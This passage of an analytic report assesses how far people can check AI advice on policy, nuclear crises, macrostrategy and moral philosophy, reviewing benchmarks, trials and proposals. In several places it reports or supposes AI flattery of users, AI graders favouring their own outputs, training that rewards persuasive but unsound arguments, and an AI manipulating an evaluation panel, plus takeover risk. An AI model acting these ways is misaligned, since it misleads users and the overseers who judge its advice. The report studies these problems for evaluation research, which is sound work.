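|---|---|---|---|---|
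| General release now | 1 | 2% | 2 | −1 |
| Vetted customers only | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| General release after three months of work on safeguards | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.6 | +0.2 |

If the tool omits the last option, it will recommend vetted customers. Its arithmetic will be correct, and varying the numbers in the first two rows will not reveal the missing option. Wrong values are just as hard to spot. Halving the harm to 50 would put it below the break-even point of about 67 times the benefit and reverse the ranking of the first two options, but the company cannot calculate which figure is right.

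A pilot study of government preparations for AI crises shows how varying an analysis's inputs can test its conclusions. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 capabilities a government might need, such as mobilising its institutions or containing a deployed AI system, against a range of disaster scenarios. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, including one that favours those that help in the most futures and one based only on the worst cases. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, so a government might be able to act before deciding how much risk to accept. The researchers treat the ranking itself as tentative because they covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice.

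However, all of these rules use the same scenarios, so agreement among them does not show that the scenarios are the right ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners failed to anticipate the spread by people without symptoms that defined COVID-19. They also note that 12 of 15 national planning scenarios in the United States were about terrorism. They propose choosing three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and finding a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This reveals gaps along the chosen dimensions but not any others.

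Another remedy is to let the tool reject all the listed options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, each with a fixed set of options, and reran a small sample with "None of the above" added. On arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models picked the new option in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, a rather obvious option that the original list had left out. Across all four subjects in the benchmark, though, at least one of two experts could match most of the models' alternatives to the same model's usual answer, so the omissions were often less serious than they looked.

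### Good outcomes and good decisions

Judging the tool by how its past recommendations turned out, instead of making these checks, can mislead because good decisions sometimes have bad outcomes. In an experiment reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), people imagined driving a passenger to the airport by one of two routes, on which drivers arrive late 11% and 15% of the time. All the participants were told they had taken the better route, and half were also told that they had got stuck behind a truck and the passenger had missed the flight. They then chose a route for the next trip. Without AI help, the share choosing the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight than after a smooth trip.

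A single late arrival is almost no evidence about which route is better. A driver would have to take each route about 1,100 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An AI company makes a handful of major release decisions a year. If it wrongly chooses general release and the chance of serious misuse is 2%, it will see no serious misuse 98% of the time and may well conclude that it decided correctly.

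AI advice can help people see this. Among participants shown AI advice by default in BIT's study, the gap was only 10 points. The advice also made them less likely to stick with a meeting room because they had already paid for it. But it made them more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior offer that a seller adds to make an expensive one look better. The AI correctly explained the decoy's purpose but still recommended the expensive offer. The sample was large (3,793 British and American adults), but only 70% of those shown the advice finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

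### Experiments on policy and crisis advice

There is little research on how well AI advises on high-stakes policy. Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluate AI on statecraft. Seven of these use games such as *Diplomacy*. Governments may have run secret tests that such a search would miss.

Wargames are the best-developed part of this literature. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. None of the models chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Their performance also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, Claude Sonnet 4 won every time and GPT-5.2 never won. In games with a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won only a third and GPT-5.2 won 75%. Someone who had tested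 only crises without deadlines would therefore have picked the wrong model for a crisis with one, assuming that winning the game is a fair measure of good advice. That assumption is doubtful when both sides have nuclear weapons.

Payne's games had no human players for comparison. An earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The wargame dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

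The nuclear benchmark has no human baseline or right answers either, but it does measure consistency, which requires neither. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser whose recommendation on nuclear weapons changes from run to run is not much use, and a buyer could discover this problem in an afternoon. Consistency alone doesn't prove that advice is good, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

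*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that leading models can write coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt to competitors and changing conditions. If AI policy advice has the same weakness, it will be worst at predicting how rivals will respond, which is the most important question in the release case.

### Advice to people with real decisions

Officials are already using AI before better evidence is available. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025.

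Researchers know most about routine public work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial in which randomly chosen staff had AI help on two tasks. Human graders rated the AI group's answers 17% higher on a document-understanding task and 12% lower on a data task. The registered plan was for only 38 people with AI and 38 without on each task, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the opposite results on the two tasks are a good reason to test a tool on the particular work it will do.

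In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps officials in Colorado draft questions to people claiming unemployment benefits. In a randomized trial on real past cases, officials rated the tool highly, and their results with it looked much better than the historical record. But they did no better and were no faster than a control group working without it in the same test environment. An agency that relied on user satisfaction or a before-and-after comparison would have bought the tool, even though the trial did not find a benefit.

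The largest trial, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann's *Courts of Tomorrow*, had a more positive result. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One group got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general seminar, and the third got only the seminar. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, districts with a moderate share of specially trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases, while access to the assistant did little by itself. The quality of rulings held steady or improved slightly, but a language model did much of the grading, and two lawyers validated its method.

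None of these trials involved advice on a national policy, let alone one that affects catastrophic risk. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (De Silva et al., 2026), a registered trial with government officials in Sri Lanka, comes closer. It runs until 2028, and in the registration the researchers describe the effect of such tools on the use of evidence in policymaking as untested. Funders who have to choose before then will have to commission their own tests.

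### Four tests a chooser can commission

The most obvious test is blind grading, in which experts compare memos by the AI and by human analysts without knowing which is which. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) used this design for Chinese social security policy; three experts independently ranked recommendations presented in random order. Blinding is hard to maintain because AI writing tends to be longer and smoother. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) warns that such polish can lead people to defer to a text without enough scrutiny. An editor can give all the memos the same format and length, but experts will still favor advice that fits what they already believe, and they may all be wrong about the effects of a new rule.

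Expert time is expensive, so a chooser may want an AI to do the grading. *PolicyLLM* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between an AI grader's scores and those of doctoral candidates in public policy. But in *Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, both AI graders agreed with each of the two human raters clearly less than the humans agreed with each other. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), two of three AI graders gave higher scores to their own outputs. The grader should at least come from a different developer than the tool, and people should regrade a sample.

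Planted errors test the review process as well as the tool. Someone inserts known mistakes into the source material or a finished memo, such as a wrong date, a misread clause or a missing option, and counts how many the tool or its human reviewers catch. The count also gives a rough estimate of the errors that remain. If reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted errors and find 12 genuine ones, they are probably catching about 80%, so the memo contained about

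12 / 0.8 = 15

genuine errors, and three are still there. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and they are probably harder. Realistic mistakes also take skilled work to invent. When Abdurahaman and colleagues tried to generate claims for their benchmark automatically, the systems struggled to produce complex ones, and the researchers had to correct much of the output by hand.

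In a replay, the tool advises on a past decision using only what people knew at the time. A tester could give it information available in January 2025 and ask how chipmakers, allied governments and the incoming administration would react to the Diffusion Framework. Leakage is a problem, as it is for forecasts, because any recent model was probably trained on text about the framework's revocation. If the tool recommends something nobody tried, there is also no result to compare it with. Some researchers compare the advice with official documents instead. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) uses the official explanatory memoranda for Romanian Senate bills as its ground truth. A match shows that the model can reconstruct the official case for a bill, which is useful, but the case may still be unsound.

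A tester can expose flattery by changing what the user seems to want and checking whether the advice changes too. Flattery is a serious weakness in an adviser and seems to be common. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a donation experiment, 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of human advisers. Donations did not differ significantly between people with AI advice, human advice and none, so there is no sign that the flattery changed anyone's behaviour. Flattery might still sway a minister who already wants to approve a risky release, or make the minister harder to dissuade.

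The simplest version of the test sends the same request twice, once from a user who favours strict chip controls and once from a user who opposes them. The recommendation may legitimately change, because the users have different goals, but the estimate of how much smuggling to expect should not. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, show with a mathematical model why two versions are too few. An adviser that wants to please tilts its message towards what the user would like to believe, and the damage is greatest when the user's preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions. So the tester should vary the two separately:

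| | Believes controls work | Believes controls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Favours controls | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Opposes controls | Version 3 | Version 4 |

A test with only versions 1 and 4, the typical supporter and the typical opponent, would miss the cases where flattery does most harm. In Egorov and Sonin's model, comparing all the versions shows how closely the advice follows the facts, even though the tester cannot change the facts. Each version needs many runs, because a tool whose answers vary on identical prompts will produce differences unrelated to flattery. A tool that gives everyone the same wrong estimate will still pass the test.

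### Form and facts

The calculation in a decision analysis is easier to check. The company's staff can recompute the release analysis in minutes, try their own figure for the harm and see where the recommendation changes. But the probabilities and values often have no source document for a reviewer to check, and a reviewer can't tell from the calculation that an option is missing.

The factual claims in a policy analysis are relatively easy to check. A lawyer can confirm what a rule requires, and a researcher can trace a historical claim to its source. RAND has already used language models to do most of the drafting of the report by Sarma and colleagues, which human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised. A memo's reasoning is harder to check, because it can move from a well-sourced precedent to a confident prediction without showing how much the prediction depends on the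 precedent. Writing the argument out as a decision analysis would make that step explicit, and requiring a source for each number would let reviewers apply some of the same factual checks to the calculation.

Neither tool offers a track record like the one a forecaster can build over hundreds of resolved questions. How much a buyer can verify also depends on the buyer's expertise. A legislature with lawyers and a research service can check much of a policy memo but may not notice a badly framed calculation. A small foundation can rerun a spreadsheet but would have to pay someone to identify missing options.

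## Verifiability of macrostrategy and moral philosophy: advice with no agreed test

Expert reviewers can check much of a policy memo, but they are less able to check advice on macrostrategy and moral philosophy, because they disagree about the answers and often about how to find them. The AI company in the release case needs advice on both subjects. It wants to know whether faster AI research is good for humanity in the long run, and whether the interests of the model's copies count when the company decides how widely to release the model.

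### Late facts and disputed facts

Whether faster AI research is good for humanity depends largely on facts, but a company that speeds it up will see the result too late to act on it. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had held back. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of resolved questions a year, whereas a macrostrategist may have only one transition to advanced AI to learn from. Macrostrategists also have to work out which questions matter most, which forecasting contests don't test because the organisers choose the questions.

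Whether the copies' interests count is a harder kind of question. Part of it is whether the copies can suffer, which is presumably a matter of fact, though nobody knows how to observe it. The rest is the moral question of how much their suffering, if they can suffer, should weigh against a human's. Moral realists think such questions have answers that are true whatever anyone believes. Anti-realists think the answers depend on people's attitudes, or that there are none. Even realists can disagree about what would show that an answer is right.

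Researchers can partly work around a long wait for the facts that would test a prediction, as Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay he wrote in a personal capacity, though he works at Anthropic. For example, nobody in 2025 could check most of the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, but researchers could grade shorter-term or older forecasts to see which kinds of reasoning did well. Researchers never get such feedback on ethical claims. Even when philosophers come to agree on something, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

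Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?* He argues that people know many things nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they drift out of the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. He also argues that evolution produced this ability by accident while selecting for reproduction, so developers who aim at it directly should be able to match it. A reader commenting on Forethought's website objects that the belief about stars rests on well-tested physics. The five-minute universe is a better example because no observation could rule it out, but hardly anyone takes that possibility seriously, whereas thoughtful people disagree about the moral questions that AI raises.

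### Training on approval

Developers often improve a model by training it to give answers that people rate highly. In programming, they can also run the code to catch programs that look good but don't work. In philosophy, they may have no check other than the ratings.

Suppose the company trains a model to advise on the moral status of its copies. One answer is sound but leaves the issue messy, and another gives a neat principle but has a gap in its argument. If raters choose the neat one 55% of the time, training will push the model towards neat principles with flawed arguments. The ratings will rise as the model gets better at producing them, so the company will think the advice is improving.

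Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools steering beliefs away from the truth in ways that users fail to detect. Its main concern is automated conceptual research, because people are bad at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or only satisfied them. A tool can mislead people this way without having goals of its own, and an AI system that did want power could exploit the same weakness on purpose.

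Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful by relying on the underlying model's generally sensible judgement. The danger arises when a developer tries to make a tool excellent without a good way to measure excellence. This argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with the donation experiment in which AI advisers affirmed what people were doing much more often than human advisers did. Flattery is also easier to detect than a subtle flaw in a moral theory.

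Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and the nature of philosophy, also worries about the pace of progress. Today's AI systems need far more data than humans do to learn a skill, so they become superhuman first where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding. Data and feedback are scarce in philosophy and long-range strategy. In a June 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Dai discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its technical abilities. If it does, companies will have AI that can transform the world before they have AI that can advise them on whether to use it.

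People will probably notice when an AI's philosophy looks bad and won't rely on it, but this doesn't protect them from a model whose training has made its bad philosophy look good.

### Evaluations of AI philosophy

Researchers can still measure some philosophical skills. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people can often agree on whether an argument is good without agreeing on its conclusion. For example, philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, can agree that an objection about infinite populations is irrelevant to someone who has explicitly set infinite cases aside.

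The dataset contains 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and decision theory. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target. One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
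2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument's second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. A tempting but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

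GPT-5, the best model tested, did better than that example suggests. Its scores differed from the main expert's by a weighted average of 0.208, compared with 0.139 for a second expert on the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues conclude that top models were beginning to approach expert performance. Those models date from 2025, and current models are much stronger in general, so the gap may well have closed.

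The results give Dai's argument mixed support. Extra "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before answering, hardly helped. With it, a measure of how often models ranked critiques in the wrong order fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. But newer and larger models generally did better, so some of what makes models more capable also makes them better judges of arguments.

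The experts agreed fairly well. They scored a sample of 52 critiques separately, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. But there were only a handful of raters, one of whom scored nearly the whole dataset, and a different group might have agreed less. A model could also score well by relying on style, since the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong and the AI-written ones tended to be weak.

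*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whole answers instead of critiques. A panel that began with 16 philosophy scholars and students wrote questions they thought would separate humans from AI. Eleven professors answered one question each, and a chatbot answered all of them. The panel then graded the answers out of 5 without knowing who had written them.

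| Year | Model | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI was ahead even on originality, by 3.8 to 3.6. But the panel's opinion of AI philosophy fell that year, and in interviews its members said AI lacked originality, among other things. Perhaps their grading scheme missed what they value in philosophy, or perhaps they dislike AI philosophy mainly when they know an AI wrote it. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) supports the second explanation, since it found that evaluators' beliefs about AI writing significantly influenced their scores. The professors' answers may not have been their best work, since participants received 40 yuan a year, less than $6.

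Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of AI macrostrategy. The closest is probably *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament in which people and AI models predicted how technology ventures would turn out. The AI won, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. Felipe Csaszar, one of the tournament's researchers, cautions that the setting was narrow and that strategy has no recognised world champion for an AI to beat. Ventures also have thousands of precedents, unlike the arrival of AI that can do its own research.

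*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* also explains why expert opinion is a poor substitute for outcomes. In an earlier study, AI ratings of start-up pitches had a 52% correlation with those of venture capitalists. Without knowing how the start-ups did, nobody can tell whether the correlation reflects shared insight or shared bias. Scoring an AI macrostrategist by its agreement with human macrostrategists would raise the same problem.

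### A ladder of graders

If people are better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it, they could train AI to do philosophy better than they can. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the escalating ladder. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to build better systems. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders should ignore whether they like a conclusion, unless it is so plainly wrong that there must be a serious error behind it.

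The agreement among Cooper's experts is some evidence that the bottom of the ladder is solid. Higher up, it is less clear. Suppose the graders overrate elegant but unsound arguments by a certain number of points. Each new generation inherits a share k of that bias and adds 2 points of its own, so

new bias = k × old bias + 2.

If the first AI generation has a bias of 2 points and k is 0.5, the next two have biases of 3 and 3.5, and the bias never exceeds 4. If k is 1.5, because each generation learns to exploit its graders' weakness, the bias grows to 5, then 9.5, and passes 26 by the fifth generation. The two cases could look the same to someone who sees only the grades, since every generation would get good marks from the one before.

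A developer could estimate k by building the same ladder in mathematics, hiding the correct answers from the graders, and checking the results against those answers at the end. If the ladder failed in mathematics, it would be hard to trust in philosophy. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because elegance may mislead philosophers more than it misleads mathematicians.

Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and how selecting against conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. That is a real danger on the lowest rung, since philosophers in a slave-owning society might well have marked down an AI that argued for abolition.

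Better reasoning might also not lead to a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal utilitarian and an ideal Kantian, who puts duties and respect for persons first, might reason equally well and never agree. In that case the ladder would produce excellent philosophers who give incompatible advice, and the company would still have to choose between them.

### Methods that win on checkable questions

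The researcher Carl Shulman suggested another approach in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. It works roughly like this:

1. Write down rules of reasoning in plain language, such as "consider whether you would accept this argument if it favoured the other political side".
2. Train AI systems to follow different sets of rules.
3. See which sets give the best results on questions with known answers.
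4. Keep the winning set short and simple, so that nobody can hide a list of preferred conclusions in it.
5. Try to train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and tighten them if it succeeds.
6. Apply the rules to questions that nobody can check.

Simple rules can make a big difference. Shulman's example is the registered report, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Only around half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas registered reports seem to replicate about as often as they should. Shulman would also test the rules on very hard questions from the past, for instance by checking whether an AI given only the data available in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics.

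The last step is the weak one. Suppose the AI company tests two methods. The first is to find the simplest theory that fits most of the evidence and treat the exceptions as errors. The second is to change the theory until it fits the exceptions too. The company picks the first method because it gets 85 of 100 questions from physics, medicine and forecasting right, while the second gets 70 (the figures are invented). The first method does better because many odd results in those subjects really are errors.

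It then asks about general release, which would create 100 million copies of the model, each with a barely pleasant existence worth 1 unit of welfare. Misuse would cost people an expected 40 million units. The simplest theory that fits most moral judgements is to add up everyone's welfare:

100 million − 40 million = +60 million.

So the simplifier recommends release. Most people would be appalled at letting humans come to serious harm so that a huge number of programs can each be very slightly content. The simplifier treats that reaction as an error, while the case-keeper treats it as evidence against adding up welfare and advises against release.

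Another thermometer can show whether the first was faulty, but nothing comparable can show whether the moral reaction is an error. The simplifier's 85 points are therefore relevant only if moral reactions go wrong for the same reasons as measurements. Let t be the chance that the method which wins on checkable questions is also better in ethics for such a reason. If there is no such connection, assume the winner is no likelier than the loser to be better. The chance that the company has picked the better method is then

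t + (1 − t)/2.

If t is 0.4, the chance is 70%. Ten thousand more checkable questions would make the company more confident that the simplifier is good at physics, medicine and forecasting, but would not change t. If habits that help in one of the two subjects hurt in the other, the chance could be below 50%.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right reasoning might differ between the two kinds of question, but thinks this proposal is about as close to a solution as anyone can get. A commenter on Forethought's website disagrees, arguing that people can also examine whether the rules are plausible in themselves, without extrapolating from past successes. A reply suggests adding philosophical questions that people are already confident about. That would help, but deciding which answers count as right itself requires a philosophical method.

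The proposal still looks useful for the factual parts of moral disputes. Shulman points out that people who wanted to keep women out of professions often relied on false claims about what would happen if women entered them. An AI good at checkable questions could have refuted those claims without settling any moral theory. Such an AI could do even more for macrostrategy, where the questions have factual answers and the reasoning resembles forecasting.

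### Agreement between separate systems

Shulman also hopes that people from rival parties, countries and religions could each train their own AI to predict the world accurately, and that these AIs would give the same answers. Science is a precedent, since religions have incompatible creation stories but scientists from all of them agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Bentham's Bulldog would likewise trust AI philosophers most on the points where they agree.

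The value of agreement depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose three systems each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. When they agree, they are right with probability

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%.

If they all learned the same mistakes from the same text, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time.

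Today's models are probably closer to that second case on moral questions, because their developers train them on much the same writing. The scientists in Shulman's example could examine rocks and fossils as well as read each other's books. Developers could make the systems more independent by using different texts, training methods and rules of reasoning. Disagreement would be useful even without those changes. If three similar models give three different answers on the moral status of copies, the company has good reason not to treat any of them as an authority.

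### Experiments on persuasion

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes testing how people respond to AI advice. Researchers would choose questions whose answers they know but the participants don't, have an AI argue for true and false answers, and record which kinds of argument lead participants to the true ones.

The most persuasive argument may not be the best guide. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI argues for the true answer half the time and the false one half the time:

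| Type of argument | People persuaded when it is true | People persuaded when it is false | Share of persuaded people who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid analogy | 30 in 100 | 25 in 100 | 55% |
| A list of comparable past cases | 20 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 80% |

Training on approval would favour the analogy because it persuades more people, but a developer who had run the experiment would favour the list of cases and warn users about analogies.

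Finnveden cites a related proposal by Tom Davidson to train AI systems to manipulate people in experiments, study the techniques the systems discover and teach people to recognise them. Finnveden thinks experiments with people are urgent. Researchers may later be able to test AI on past events, but they can't test people this way because people already know what happened. An experiment that needs people to forecast events and wait for the outcomes has to start early.

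These experiments address epistemic misalignment more directly than the other remedies because they measure whether the tool makes its users' beliefs more accurate. However, they still rely on questions with known answers. Finnveden expects the results to differ between technical questions, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw, and politically charged ones, such as what would follow from an American deal with China on AI. Researchers who want to improve macrostrategy should therefore use political questions whose answers will become known later. For purely moral questions, the experiments can identify arguments that work equally well for any conclusion, and there is good reason to distrust such arguments. But the experiments cannot identify the correct conclusion.

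### Philosophy that people would endorse

Carlsmith doubts that every moral question has a correct conclusion, and instead wants AI systems to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, which the essay calls human-like philosophy. On this view, philosophy partly involves extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who believes in treating others decently has to work out what that means for pigs in medical experiments or for copies of an AI model. There may be several consistent ways to extend the concept, and people may care about extending it in their own way even if no fact makes that way right.

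This makes testing somewhat easier, because researchers can observe whether people accept a principle after careful thought, even though they may have no way to observe whether it is true. The AI company could recruit a panel, ask the AI to predict what its members will believe about the copies after a month of study, and then let them hear the best arguments on every side. If the members reached different conclusions from those predicted, the AI would have misjudged how they reason. Researchers could repeat this on many questions to build a track record, which moral philosophy otherwise lacks.

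People differ, so the company would have to decide whose reflection counts in this test. A month is also a short time, and some questions may be too complicated for any unaided human. The most serious problem is manipulation. Carlsmith imagines an AI that knows people's answers will depend on how it explains a situation. If such an AI supplied the panel's reading, it could make its own prediction come true. The company could reduce this risk by giving separate groups material from different sources and comparing their conclusions.

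A model could predict exactly how people would extend the idea of honesty and still act on a different idea. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, though perhaps later than would be useful, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. He suggests studying how models behave when they have room to reflect, examining their internal reasoning, and training them on excellent examples of human philosophy. The most valuable examples would show people applying a principle to a real decision, which academic papers rarely do.

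Moral realists will object that people can reflect carefully and still be wrong. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein leans towards asking AI to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, but expects the two to converge eventually. If they do, the panel is a reasonable test for realists too, though realists have no obvious replacement for it if they don't.

### Better than the people now deciding

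Somebody will make the release decision whether or not AI can do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that humanity could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI will probably come closer to them than humans do even if it never finds them. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. Many company boards would have trouble doing philosophy better than most undergraduates.

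This comparison is an easier test than finding the truth. Experts could read the board's reasoning about the copies and the AI's without knowing which was which, and look for factual errors, contradictions and unanswered objections. They could do the same for a macrostrategy memo. An AI that did better on all three counts could still have the wrong values or overlook the most important consideration, but so could the board.

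The argument is weaker if the AI replaces many human advisers at once. People make different mistakes and can argue each other out of some of them, whereas a single popular tool would repeat the same mistake to all its users. Forethought describes a related danger, "trust lock-in", in which a tool that people trust early may keep that trust by recommending itself, even after better tools exist. Expert grading would not reveal a flaw that the experts share with the tool.

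The case for building is therefore strongest for tools that find objections and leave people to judge them. Cooper's results suggest that experts can tell whether an objection is good, and a company that receives a bad one loses only the time it takes to reject it. The company's board would need much more trust in a tool that told it how much weight to give a copy's suffering, and nobody yet knows how to establish that trust.

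## Stakes: how much catastrophic risk better advice could remove

Better advice can only prevent disasters that come from bad judgement. In an essay for Forethought on AI for epistemics, Finnveden calls these "unforced errors" and attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to them. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, Finnveden's estimated probability of an AI takeover would more than halve. Finnveden makes a similar claim about human extinction, because very few powerful people want it and the others could probably stop those few from being able to cause it.

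This is one person's estimate, with no calculation behind it. It also assumes that people hold accurate beliefs, and accurate forecasts from a tool are not enough on their own to bring that about. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, and accurate beliefs would cut it to 4%. A tool with a one-in-five chance of giving the relevant people those beliefs would reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points on average, instead of 6.

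### Mistakes or incentives

80,000 Hours also thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding rather than malice, but concedes that people sometimes know about a problem and still fail to act or coordinate. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. A better forecast of a war's losses would not make either side's promises more believable.

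Recent events in the AI industry fit both explanations. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing AI development made little sense because the models were too weak to act coherently on their own. By September 2026 he had seen much more evidence of how they fail, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The industry appears to be correcting a misjudgement.

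The companies' behaviour has changed less than their statements. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's pause in training Astra lasted little more than two weeks. Anthropic delayed the main training stage of its next flagship by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and Amodei had said that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

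According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Amodei blames commercial incentives for creating a "race to the bottom" and says that only a law can ensure wide compliance. If he is right, a better forecast would do little for Anthropic, which already knows the danger. But someone can know that a risk exists and still misjudge its size. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Critics such as David Sacks question Amodei's motives, and if they are right, his public statements are poor evidence of what he believes.

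### A danger that both sides share

Game theory helps to show when a more accurate belief would change what a competitor does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development of AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner of the race gets A and the loser gets B. Equally fast countries have equal chances, while a careful country facing a faster rival wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. A country with a careful rival gains by accelerating only if

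(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of catastrophic risk | Both careful | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| c = 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |

If both countries think the cost is 10, each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although each would prefer that both be careful. If they learn that the cost is really 20, each does best by staying careful as long as the other does. An adviser who corrected their estimates from 10 to 20 would make restraint possible. Correcting an estimate from 2 to 10 would not, because each country would still do better by accelerating.

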